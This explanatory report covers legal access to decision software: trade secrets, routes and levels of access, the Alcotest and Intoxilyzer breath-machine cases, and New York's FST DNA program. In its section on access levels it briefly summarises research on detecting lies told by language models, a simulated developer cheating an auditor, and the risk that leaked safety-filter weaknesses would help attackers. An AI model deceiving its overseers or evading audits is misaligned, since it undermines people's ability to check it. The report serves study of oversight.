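# Legal rights to inspect automated decision software, and what they imply for access to AI safety mechanisms

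## Decision software, trade secrets and the five levels of access

Legal rights to inspect automated decision software let outsiders see how a program reaches its results, even when its owner wants to keep it closed. In a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors used TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program whose code no outsider had examined, to tie Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett asked to see the code, but the program's maker, Cybergenetics, called it a trade secret. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled that his expert must have access under a confidentiality order.

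Similar disputes have arisen over breath-alcohol machines, parole scores, home-care budgets, credit ratings and welfare software. In each, an outsider wants to see the decision logic, meaning whatever turns a case's inputs into its result. The form of that logic determines what an inspector has to ask for.

### Rules, formulas and trained models

In a rule-based program, people write the logic down as instructions. A benefits office might set weekly hours of home care with this one:

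`if needs_help_bathing and lives_alone: hours = 20, otherwise: hours = 12`

That line is source code, the human-readable text that programmers turn into running software. Anyone who reads it knows the rule and can object to it.

A statistical formula replaces the rule with arithmetic. A credit score might start at 500, lose 40 points for each missed payment and gain 5 for each year at the same address. Statisticians estimate these numbers from past cases. Programmers may keep them in a settings file separate from the code, and an inspector then needs both. TrueAllele, a related but much larger program, has about 170,000 lines of code. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. Pickett's expert told the court that dozens or hundreds of adjustable values affect how systems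 like it behave.

Nobody writes the rule in a trained model. The developer writes a general calculation and runs it over many examples while a training procedure adjusts its numbers, the model weights, until the outputs fit. Suppose the benefits office trains a tiny model to set the same hours. Let *b* be 1 if the applicant needs help bathing and 0 if not, and let *a* be 1 if the applicant lives alone and 0 if not. The code is now:

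`h = max(0, w1*b + w2*a + w3)`
`hours = w4*h + w5`

With the weights 1, 1, −1, 8 and 12, this program reproduces the written rule exactly, giving 20 hours to a person who needs help and lives alone and 12 to everyone else. Changing the second weight to −1 and the third to 0 reverses the rule for people who need help, without any change to the source code. A person who needs help bathing then gets 20 hours if they live with family and 12 if they live alone.

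A person can work through five weights by hand. Llama 70B, a language model examined in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), has about 70 billion weights, and nobody can read them as rules. An order to produce "the source code" therefore shows how a rule-based program makes decisions but leaves most of a trained model's decision-making undisclosed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside checks on AI companies, accordingly puts weights under access to the model's internals, and source code in a separate class with training data, logs and company documents.

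### What makes a trade secret, and when a court will open it

Code, formulas and weights can all be trade secrets. Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information must meet three conditions to be a trade secret: people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it; it has commercial value because it is secret; and whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The American definition, in the United States Code, *§1839. Definitions* (2021), is much the same and explicitly mentions formulas, programs and codes. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, divides the American definition into three matching elements.

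Trade secret protection covers theft and breach of confidence, but both laws allow reverse engineering. The directive also treats a disclosure as lawful wherever European or national law requires it, and it leaves in place any rule that obliges a company to reveal secrets to the public or to an authority in the public interest. Proving that code is a trade secret therefore does not establish that a company may withhold it from a court or a regulator.

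Software owners in American courts turn to the trade-secret privilege, a rule of evidence that lets a holder refuse to reveal a secret unless the need for it outweighs the harm of disclosure. Lawyers call such a privilege "qualified". The South Carolina Supreme Court explained how it works in *Hartsock v. Goodyear Dunlop Tires North America Ltd* (2018), a case about a fatal crash. The dead woman's estate blamed a burst tyre and wanted papers on its design and chemical composition, which Goodyear withheld. Courts usually decide such disputes in three steps. The holder first shows that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure would do harm. The party seeking it then shows that it is relevant and necessary to the case. Finally, the judge weighs the need against the harm.

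States differ on how much need the party asking for a trade secret must show. South Carolina requires "substantial need", which means the party must show exactly how going without the information would damage its case so badly that an unjust result is a real threat, not merely a possibility. More than a third of the states have an evidence rule with different wording. New Jersey's rule lets the owner refuse only if the refusal will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". One South Carolina judge agreed with the majority about what an owner must hand over and dissented only from the label "privilege", which he thought added nothing.

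Judges can usually allow limited access to confidential material. They can read disputed papers themselves before deciding what the other side may see, which lawyers call in camera review. They can also issue a protective order, which lets named people see the material and forbids them to use or share it for anything else. The trial judge had done both in *Buergofol GmbH v. Omega Liner Company, Inc* (2025), which the Federal Circuit reviewed. Buergofol, which makes films for pipe liners, had sued a former customer over patents and then withheld papers on what its films contained. It first produced a declaration and 21 redacted pages, which the trial judge found insufficient. She read the withheld papers in camera, accepted that publicity could hurt the company, and ordered it to give them only to the customer's outside attorney. The appeals court left her order in place because Buergofol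 had offered only conjecture that someone might violate it.

The same balancing applies to who on the other side may see the material. The Sedona Conference, which publishes guidance for litigators, weighs the risk of a leak against the party's need to prepare its case when considering whether in-house lawyers, experts or employees should have access. European courts hearing claims of stolen trade secrets can also restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group, but Article 9 of the directive requires that group to include at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers.

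Businesses routinely disclose trade secrets to each other on these terms. Brookings, in *It's time to end the trade secret evidentiary privilege*, contrasts that practice with criminal trials, where makers of forensic software have used the privilege to block questioning by the defence. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty* finds that courts in patent cases have generally limited the privilege, and argues that the claim to disclosure should be stronger when someone is accused of a crime. This argument is persuasive because an opponent in a patent suit is often a competitor who could profit from the secret, while a criminal defendant seldom is. Software owners, however, are more concerned about the defence's expert than the defendant. Cybergenetics told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had built similar software and that its code would be valuable to them.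 The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar the use of the privilege to deny the defence access to evidence in criminal cases.

### Four legal routes to access

A demand for access needs a legal basis, and the basis largely decides who may ask and how much they get.

Parties to a lawsuit rely on the rules of evidence, and criminal defendants can also invoke due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair proceedings. The Appellate Division reasoned that a defendant without the code may be unable to cross-examine the prosecution's expert meaningfully, but it required defendants to show a "particularized need", meaning a specific reason the material matters to their case. Litigation can provide access to the source code itself, but only to people with a live case, and a protective order may prevent one defendant's expert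 from sharing what they learn with the next defendant.

Under European data-protection law, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" without first going to court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an intelligible explanation, which a bare formula would not satisfy.

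Public-records laws let journalists and other members of the public see government files, usually without a personal stake in the decision. These laws cover only what a public body holds, and a contractor may have kept the code. Many also exempt business secrets. The EU directive does not interfere with these laws, so an authority may still release information a company has submitted where the records law requires or allows it.

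Regulators can request information without a lawsuit or a complaint from a victim. Each data-protection authority in the EU has the power to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks, and its staff owe a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave. In practice, this power may yield less information than its wording suggests. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by the investigator's level of access. Its standard example of an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs is an outside regulator, who needs the developer's cooperation to see more.

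### Five levels of access

A successful demand may produce anything from one page of text to the whole program. The five levels of access within this range are explanation, documents, testing, expert inspection and publication.

An explanation goes to the affected person. It identifies the data that influenced the decision and, at its best, shows how a different income or address would have changed the result. The recipient can spot a wrong birth date or a factor that should not have been used. But one explanation cannot reveal a pattern across thousands of people, and the recipient cannot check whether it is true. In the Austrian case, the information supplied showed very good credit standing, but the applicant had been refused a phone contract at €10 a month because of the actual profile.

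Documents let an inspector check the explanation. The New Jersey ruling covered records of testing, design, bug reports, changes and program requirements as well as code. Such records can reveal features that nobody tested and defects that the developer knew about, though they will not list errors the developer never noticed. They can also show that the version tested was not the version used. Upturn, a non-profit group that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version of TrueAllele used against Pickett was newer than every validation study cited in its favour.

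In testing, the inspector runs chosen cases through the system and studies the results. For some questions, this is nearly all the inspector needs. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups unequally to varying degrees, then had an automated auditor estimate the gap between the groups' average predictions. When the auditing program was reasonably large, more queries reduced the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

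Testing is much weaker at detecting rare faults and cheating. If a faulty line of code affects only applicants over ninety, a test that includes no such applicant will miss it. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that software can be right on every sample in a study and wrong on samples unlike them. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answer detected this no better than chance, however many queries it made. Detection improved when the auditor could also see the raw score behind the answer and some of the model's inner layers.

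In expert inspection, a specialist examines the code or the model itself, normally under a protective order. The 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which the New Jersey judges relied on, distinguished between whether DNA software uses a scientifically valid method and whether the program carries out that method correctly. Published studies mainly address the method. An expert with the code can compare the program with its description line by line and find functions that no description mentions.

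For a trained model, the expert needs the weights, or at least the model's internal activity as it runs, and has less certain tools. Goyal and colleagues tested detectors for lies told by four language models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the inner layers, the detectors scored 0.90 on average. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to further layers added little. Even with the fullest access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the detectors' training, so inside access was a poor guide to lies the auditors had not prepared for.

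This level also carries the greatest risk short of publication. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator can infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that leaked knowledge of a safety filter's weak points would help attackers. They propose non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire, and records of who opened which file, all of which are familiar from other industries. They think these measures can probably contain the risk but would take some staff time.

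Publishing code lets anyone check it, and later defendants do not have to fight for access. But the decision logic may stay hidden if the code is published without its weights or settings, and volunteers may never read the code. Publication also cannot be undone. Under the EU directive, even a court-imposed duty of confidence ends once the information has become generally known in the trade.

Writers on AI use other names for parts of this range. "Black-box" access corresponds to testing, and "white-box" access to expert inspection of the model. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, such as word probabilities, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for access to the logs, prompts and tool records that a business customer holds, without any view of the internals.

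### Four questions for each case

Cases as different as a breath test and a welfare claim can be compared by asking who demanded access, what the court or the law required, what the inspectors found, and what changed afterwards. Who demanded access usually determines the legal route. Owners do not always hand over what a court has ordered, and Buergofol's 21 redacted pages are a mild example. The main question about the findings is whether a flaw altered anyone's result or only broke good programming practice. What changed may be the software, the evidence a court will admit, the outcome for the person who complained, or nothing.

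## Breath-alcohol machines in New Jersey and Minnesota

About fifteen years before the ruling in Corey Pickett's case, drivers in New Jersey and Minnesota asked for the source code of the machines that had tested their breath. In both states an alcohol reading of 0.08 can prove the offence by itself. The police officer who runs the test can testify about the procedure, but the software produces the reading.

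### From a breath to a number

New Jersey uses the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics. The New Jersey Supreme Court explained how it works in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The driver blows into a chamber, and the machine passes infrared energy through the breath. The more alcohol the breath contains, the more energy it absorbs. The software converts this measurement to a blood-alcohol level using an assumed ratio, in which blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. A reading of 0.08 grams of alcohol in 210 litres of breath therefore becomes 0.08 grams in a tenth of a litre of blood. The ratio understates blood alcohol for most people and overstates it for a very small number.

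A fuel cell, which produces electricity as it oxidises alcohol, takes a second measurement from the same breath. Two breaths therefore give four readings. If the four agree closely enough, the Alcotest reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. If they don't, it prompts for a third breath.

Technicians can check all this without the code by feeding the machine vapour with a known alcohol concentration. The court saw considerable force in the argument that a machine needs no further explanation if it measures known samples correctly. The drivers replied that such tests could not show whether the mechanism that produced the reading was flawed, and that a criminal conviction required more.

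### How Draeger came to open the Alcotest code

Twenty drivers arrested in Middlesex County challenged the machine. The New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as "special master" to hear the evidence and report back. Draeger, the manufacturer, told him that the source code was proprietary. King proposed a protective order and invited the company to join the case, but it declined to join and refused to show the code on any terms. He concluded that he could hold the refusal against the machine. In February 2007, after four months of hearings, he nevertheless found the machine generally reliable.

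Draeger then asked to join *State v. Chun*, and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed. The court sent the case back to King so that the drivers could have the code analysed. It wanted one independent software house to do the analysis, and its remand order allowed 90 days from receipt of the code. The two sides could not agree on a firm, so each hired its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

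The drivers' expert reported that the code contained thousands of programming errors, was written in an outdated style and followed no recognisable design standard. Draeger and the state answered that most of these were matters of taste. The court agreed and imposed no programming standard, because nobody had shown that the untidy code produced wrong results. It examined four features more closely.

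### What the reviewers found

One was the way the Alcotest combines its infrared readings. The software takes a reading every quarter of a second, averages the first two, and then averages the running figure with each new reading. For three readings, the result is:

`((r1 + r2)/2 + r3)/2 = r1/4 + r2/4 + r3/2`

An ordinary average gives each reading a weight of 1/3. Suppose the readings are 0.066, 0.076 and 0.092. Their ordinary average is 0.078, which the machine would print as 0.07. The running method gives 0.0815, which it would print as 0.08, enough to convict.

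The drivers called the method unsound. The court accepted that it was not a true average but upheld it, because the last air out of the lungs comes from deepest in them and best reflects the alcohol in the blood. The Alcotest's other rules also keep the method's effect small. The machine accepts a breath only if the infrared reading has levelled off, changing by no more than one percent in a quarter of a second, and the three readings above rise far too steeply to be accepted. The last two readings carry three quarters of the weight, and they are almost the same once the reading has levelled off.

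The court also upheld a correction for ageing fuel cells, which react more slowly and so miss some of the alcohol. When a control test detects this drift, the software raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. For example, if the infrared reading is 0.084 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.076, the software could raise the lower one to 0.078. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as "completely independent", which was untrue because the software used one to adjust the other. The court found the adjustment scientifically justified, but ordered the state to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year.

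Neither software house had noticed this correction, which Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, revealed near the end of his testimony. The court was not troubled, because the machine measured known samples accurately and the fuel-cell reading was often the higher of the two. Those are good reasons to doubt that the code was secretly inflating results, but they are weaker support for the court's statement that it was confident the code's "errors have been revealed", since two paid reviews had missed a routine that changes the evidence.

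A third feature was a plain mistake, and Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, reported it. When a driver gives three breaths, the software has six readings to compare but has reserved memory for only four. The overflow corrupts the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading is the lowest, the machine passes over it and reports the next lowest. An invented example shows the effect:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
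|---|---|---|
| First | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| Second | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.082 | 0.081 |

The second and third breaths agree, so the correct result is 0.079, printed as 0.07. The faulty program uses 0.080 and prints 0.08. The error can only raise a driver's result. Shaffer admitted that he had put it in the program.

Draeger had also switched off a routine that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. The experts mostly expected the machine to freeze after such an error rather than print a false number. The court ordered the routine restored but let past results stand.

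### Why the New Jersey results survived

Of the four features, only the memory error could produce a wrong report, and the court did not throw out the tests it affected. The printout lists all six readings correctly, so anyone can calculate the correct result by hand. The court attached a worksheet for doing so and required the state to complete it in every three-breath case.

A different problem affected pending cases more seriously, and it became known before anyone outside Draeger had examined the code. An earlier trial court had misdescribed how closely the readings must agree. Thomas Brettell, the director of the state's forensic laboratory, knew the description was mathematically wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to match it, which doubled the permitted spread. For readings averaging 0.080, the new version accepted anything from 0.070 to 0.090, while the court would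 allow only 0.075 to 0.085. Ordinarily, around five percent of drivers would have needed a third breath. The new version almost eliminated third breaths, which removed most occasions for the memory error to appear.

Brettell's testimony and a comparison of test data from two areas were enough to show this. The court barred any two-breath report that fell outside the narrower range, because a third test might have cleared the driver.

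The court also ordered changes to how the state managed the software. Only Draeger could alter the program, every printout had to show the version in use, and the state had to give the public specific notice of proposed revisions. Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers and their experts at a reasonable price. The parties had asked the court to appoint an independent firm to review future versions, but it declined.

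### What a Minnesota driver had to show

Minnesota used the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, an infrared machine made by CMI of Kentucky. In *State of Minnesota vs. Dale Lee Underdahl* (2009), the state's Supreme Court ruled on requests for the machine's code from two defendants, Dale Underdahl, who had tested at 0.23, and Timothy Brunner, who had tested at 0.18. Each had to show that the code "may relate to" his guilt or innocence.

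Underdahl argued that attacking the test method was his only possible defence, but he filed no evidence and lost. Brunner filed a memorandum and nine exhibits. They included testimony by David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on how source code had helped expose defects in voting machines, and the New Jersey drivers' expert report on the Alcotest. Neither concerned the Intoxilyzer, but they were enough to show that its code might contain relevant defects, and Brunner won.

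This was a modest form of particularised need that did not require defendants to identify errors in code they had not seen. One state's inspection could also help a driver in another, as long as the findings were public. The rule still excluded defendants who offered only argument. K&L Gates reports in *State v. Hall* (2009) that the state's Court of Appeals refused the code two months later to a driver who offered only a "bare assertion" that he needed it.

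Two dissenting justices thought even this requirement was too strict, because guilt depends on the number the code produces. They also pointed out that a judge had already granted Underdahl access to the code in the civil case over his driving licence, so he could inspect it there but not in the criminal case, where he risked jail.

### Getting the code from CMI

A driver who won a court order for the code did not automatically receive it. The state said it could not produce the code because CMI owned it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the state's request for bids had provided that copyrightable material from the contract would belong to the state.

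By then the state had sued CMI for breach of contract and copyright infringement. Their first settlement would have let drivers and their experts read the code at CMI's headquarters in Owensboro, Kentucky, in a stitched book with "Do Not Copy" on every page, alongside a redacted electronic version. A federal judge refused to approve the settlement in February 2009, in *State of Minnesota v. CMI of Kentucky, Inc*. He would not endorse terms that sent drivers to another state when some were poor enough to qualify for a public defender. He also lacked evidence that experts could analyze the code properly in the proposed formats.

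The state and CMI announced a second agreement in June 2009. Minnesota police had used the Intoxilyzer in about 24,000 of the state's 38,699 impaired-driving incidents in 2007, according to MPR News' *Breathalyzer maker agrees to give state access to code* (2009). Experts still travelled to Kentucky to examine the code. Timothy Black, who later testified for the drivers, spent six and a half hours there in August 2009 examining the code and reviewing his notes.

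### The consolidated decision of 2012

Judges eventually granted requests for the code in more than 4,200 Minnesota cases. The state Supreme Court assigned the questions these cases shared to one trial judge, Jerome Abrams, who heard evidence from 8 to 23 December 2010. The code ran to 1,113 printed pages.

The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld Abrams's finding that the Intoxilyzer's numerical results were reliable in *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012). The most damaging evidence against the drivers came from a report by Computer Forensic Services, the company they had hired, which concluded that the machine gave valid measurements and worked as designed. Other defence experts criticised the machine's limited self-tests and its failure to detect radio interference from mobile phones. Abrams found their experiments poorly documented and preferred the state's witnesses.

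Karl Schubert, who had read the code line by line, testified that a result of 0.08 was accurate only to within ten percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.072 to 0.088. Abrams thought Schubert had misapplied a published study, and ruled that whether to print a margin of error was a policy question outside the source-code dispute. Abrams's finding of reliability therefore does not establish how much confidence to place in a borderline result.

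The drivers proved one fault in the software. A breath normally had to reach 1.1 litres, but one version required about 1.8 litres from anyone who blew very hard. The machine could then label an adequate breath a "deficient sample". Police could treat that as a refusal to take the test, and a refusal meant losing one's licence for at least a year. State laboratory staff had been exchanging emails with CMI about the rules for accepting a breath sample since 2006.

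Abrams excluded deficient-sample reports from that version unless other evidence showed that the software had not caused the report, such as an officer's observation that the driver had not blown unusually hard. He also barred drivers from repeating the rejected code arguments at their own trials, though new evidence or a substantially new analysis could reopen the question. Three justices dissented, fearing that an officer's word would now be enough to rule out a software error, while the driver could not use the code to rebut it. The majority answered that a driver could still call an expert on this fault.

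### Vindication, or a reason to inspect

Denning (2013), in *Breath Tests*, writes that the state "mostly won" in Minnesota, and it mostly won in New Jersey too. Prosecutors can fairly call that a vindication, because hostile experts had examined both programs and neither court found that the basic measurement was wrong. The dispute took six years in Minnesota, and New Jersey suspended many first offenders' sentences for more than two years.

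The case for inspection is that it revealed an error the courts would otherwise have missed. King had already held four months of hearings and declared the Alcotest reliable when the memory error emerged. Tests with known vapours had not exposed it, because it appears only when a driver's first two breaths disagree. A tester who tried this could have found the error from the printout, but nobody reported doing so before the court ordered a review of the code, which Draeger had at first refused to show. Draeger's own expert found the error during that review. Even if the machine was reliable in general, the error could still have put a driver whose correct result was 0.07 over the legal limit.

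The reviews supported the machines' general use but also identified particular results that courts should not accept as printed. Neither state's Supreme Court counted how many drivers' outcomes changed, so the benefit to individuals is unknown. *Chun* still had legal effect in 2021, when New Jersey's Appellate Division cited it as precedent for opening the DNA software in Pickett's case to inspection.

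Later Alcotest disputes in New Jersey concerned calibration. In *State v. Holland* (2011), the court considered whether results were admissible when the state had calibrated the machine with a different brand of thermometer from the one named in *Chun*. The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the calibration procedure again in *State v. Cassidy* (2018). A breath tester running correct code can still give a wrong result if it is badly calibrated, and reading the source code will not reveal the calibration error.

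## New York City's DNA software and the function no one had disclosed

DNA software is harder to check than the breath machines, which technicians could test with vapour of known strength. Even a DNA mixture that scientists prepare themselves has no agreed correct likelihood ratio. Defence lawyers in New York therefore wanted the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which the crime laboratory at the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner had developed to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people.

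### Why mixed samples need software

A DNA test examines places on the genome, called loci, where people differ. FST used 15 loci. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. If a bloodstain comes from one person, an analyst can compare its alleles directly with the suspect's.

Suppose instead that two people have handled a gun, and the test finds alleles 11, 12, 14 and 15 at one locus. One person may have 11 and 12, and the other 14 and 15. The pairs could also be 11 and 14 with 12 and 15, or 11 and 15 with 12 and 14. A third person adds many more combinations. With very small samples, the test can also miss an allele or pick up a stray one, and the analyst can only estimate how many people left DNA.

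Software deals with this by calculating a likelihood ratio, as TrueAllele does. For a two-person mixture, the ratio is the probability of the observed alleles if they came from the suspect and one unknown person, divided by their probability if they came from two unknown people.

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them together, assuming that the loci vary independently.

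In an invented example, three loci have ratios of 10, 5 and 0.2, which multiply to 10. If the program drops the third locus, which fits the suspect badly, the result rises to 50. If it drops the first locus instead, the result falls to 1, which supports neither side. An omission can therefore help or hurt a suspect, depending on the locus.

FST made the calculation four times, using allele frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and the laboratory reported the lowest ratio. It described ratios up to 10 as "limited" support, up to 100 as "moderate", up to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong". The probability that the suspect left the DNA depends on the other evidence as well as the ratio. If that evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 156 would raise them to 156 to 1,000, a probability of about 13 percent.

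### Five years of refusals

In *United States v. Jones* (2020), a federal appeal, the laboratory's scientists described testing FST on 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three people whose DNA they knew. They also compared mixtures with the DNA of about 1,200 people who had not contributed to them. Of more than 500,000 such comparisons, 163, or 0.03 percent, wrongly pointed to the person as a contributor.

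The DNA subcommittee of New York's Commission on Forensic Science unanimously recommended FST in 2010 without seeing its source code. One member, the population geneticist Ranajit Chakraborty, later testified for a defendant that FST was flawed. He said he had voted yes because he expected any flaw to come out once the program was open to the public.

The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and the start of 2017, according to the news organisation ProPublica, and about 50 other jurisdictions sent it samples. When defendants asked for the code, the laboratory refused, saying that the program was proprietary, although a public agency had developed it. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory would not release the code even under a protective order, and that it also withheld working copies of the program.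 The laboratory did give defence lawyers its validation data in 2012, on paper, after litigation in another case.

The first order to hand over the code came in *US v. Johnson*. Police had found two guns in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson sometimes stayed. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for his DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. In July 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant at least to a hearing on whether to admit the DNA evidence, as the ABA Journal reported in *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Her protective order let the defence examine the code but barred its lawyers and experts from discussing or sharing it.

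### What Nathaniel Adams found

Johnson's lawyers gave the code to Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm in Ohio. He identified a function named `CheckFrequencyForRemoval`. In simplified form, it does this:

`for each locus:`
`  total = combined population frequency of the alleles in the sample`
`  if total >= 0.97 in any of the four populations: drop the locus`

The laboratory's published description of FST did not mention this rule, and the program did not alert the user when it dropped a locus. Adams wrote that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned." The laboratory called his criticisms stylistic.

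The laboratory added the function during FST's first months in use. It began casework with the program in April 2011, then discovered a mathematical problem and took the program offline. Adele Mitchell, who had helped develop FST, explained the problem at a hearing in the *Jones* case. When the alleles at a locus accounted for 97 percent or more of those in a population, two statistical adjustments could together produce a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. The laboratory considered such a locus uninformative because virtually anyone could have contributed to it, so it had the program leave the locus out.

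That reasoning holds for most suspects but not all. If a suspect carries one of the rare alleles missing from the sample, the suspect does not fit, and the locus is evidence that someone else left the DNA, but the function still discarded it.

Before returning FST to casework, the laboratory compared the old and new versions on 12 samples. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that only two lost a locus. The laboratory did not repeat the full validation or inform the state commission. Eugene Lien, an assistant director of the laboratory, said in a 2017 affidavit that it had no duty to do so because the program's methodology was unchanged. An outside audit had also found the modification acceptable, according to testimony in *Jones*.

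### From a protective order to publication

Johnson pleaded guilty to illegal gun possession, and in August 2017 Caproni sentenced him to 28 months in prison, most of which he had already served. Adams still could not tell other defendants what he had read, and the public could see only heavily redacted versions of his affidavits.

ProPublica had requested the code under public-records law that July. The medical examiner's office refused, citing the security of its computer systems, and rejected an appeal in August. On 25 September ProPublica, with help from a media-law clinic at Yale, asked Caproni to lift her protective order. The office did not oppose the motion. It still defended FST, but agreed to release the affidavits in full because it thought the redactions had worsened misunderstandings of the code.

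Caproni lifted the order in October 2017, and the news organisation ProPublica published the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The records request alone had produced nothing, and the code became public only after a court had allowed expert inspection for one defendant.

### The 2019 re-test

Publication of the code let researchers measure what the function did. Matthews and colleagues, a group that included Adams and two New York defence lawyers, ran the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures through two copies of the published program. They left the function on in one copy and switched it off in the other to imitate the early 2011 version, whose code remained unpublished.

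The function dropped at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures, or 23.7 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's testimony, as the appeals court summarized it, that no sample had reached the 97 percent level during validation. The result also suggests that 12 samples were too few to check the change.

The researchers first compared all the mixtures with their actual contributors, making 1,245 comparisons. The function tended to lower the contributors' ratios. It changed the verbal label in 36 comparisons, three of which went from a correct inclusion to a false exclusion. The researchers then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. Here the function tended to raise the ratios, making these people look somewhat more like contributors. Five results changed from exclusions to false inclusions, and the researchers counted four that changed the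 other way.

So the function made results less accurate for both groups. Mitchell had described much the same effect more favourably, testifying that it generally made a ratio less strong in either direction.

The evidence that the function put more innocent people at risk is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The detailed results show 23 false inclusions among the 28,000 comparisons with the function on and 23 with it off. Of the comparisons whose verbal label changed, 73 moved towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. Most of the 28,000 were very strong exclusions in both versions, so a likelihood ratio could rise considerably without changing what a jury would hear.

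Although the totals were equal, some people's results changed for the worse. The five new false inclusions involved four people who had left no DNA in the sample, and a defendant in their position would have had no way to learn that the program had discarded helpful data. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage the defence, and blamed a hasty repair that nobody was required to disclose.

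### How minor was the function?

In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022), Buckleton, Bright and colleagues think the effect "looks to be small" and that the function does not systematically help the prosecution. They develop STRmix, the commercial program that replaced FST in New York, so they have a stake in how courts treat requests for code, but their conclusion about the effect's size is consistent with the re-test.

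They also report that Adams thought three dropped loci should have contributed ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so leaving out all three cuts the final ratio by more than half, in the suspect's favour. Leaving out only the first would nearly double the final ratio. The rule drops loci regardless of whether they help or hurt the suspect.

Buckleton and colleagues also dispute how the defence found the function. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, from Clarkson University, credits the source code review, but they quote an email from Adams which shows that a test came first. The defence analysts had rerun a validation sample known as "Pen B" on their copy of FST, got a different likelihood ratio from the one in the laboratory's study, and traced the difference to the function.

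This is good evidence that testing can expose an undisclosed rule, but poor evidence that the defence could have done without a court order. The analysts needed a copy of FST to run, and the laboratory had refused for years to provide one. They also needed the laboratory's earlier result to compare with their own. They discovered that something was wrong by testing the software, then identified the cause by reading the code. Buckleton and colleagues accept that a code review could equally have found the function, which is described in a comment in the code. They also believe defendants should have access to source code, under supervision and a non-disclosure agreement.

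### What changed afterwards

The laboratory stopped using FST for new cases at the beginning of 2017, nine months before Caproni unsealed the code. It said that the FBI had raised the number of loci required for the national DNA database, that FST could not handle the new standard, and that adapting it would have required another long validation. Adams's confidential review came before the switch, but the laboratory denied that FST's reliability had anything to do with the decision. New Jersey prosecutors wrote in 2021 that the laboratory still used FST for new comparisons in cases it had first tested before 2017.

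Courts did not turn against FST after the disclosure. Mark Dwyer, a state judge, excluded its results from two cases in the week of the unsealing, but he had already excluded them from two others in 2014. He reasoned that scientists had not generally accepted the program and that no other laboratory used it.

*Jones*, a case about an armed robbery at a Bronx restaurant, was the clearest test of how much the disclosure could help a defendant in court. FST had produced a ratio of 1,340 for Dean Jones's DNA on a glove. Adams testified that the function made FST unreliable and that its effect needed more testing. The trial judge admitted the evidence in 2018 after a five-day hearing, and the Second Circuit upheld his decision in 2020. Both courts relied heavily on the low rate of false positives in the validation study, although the laboratory had measured that rate before it added the function.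 The appeals court also said any error would have been harmless, because Jones's DNA was on the robber's hat and phone records matched the robber's movements.

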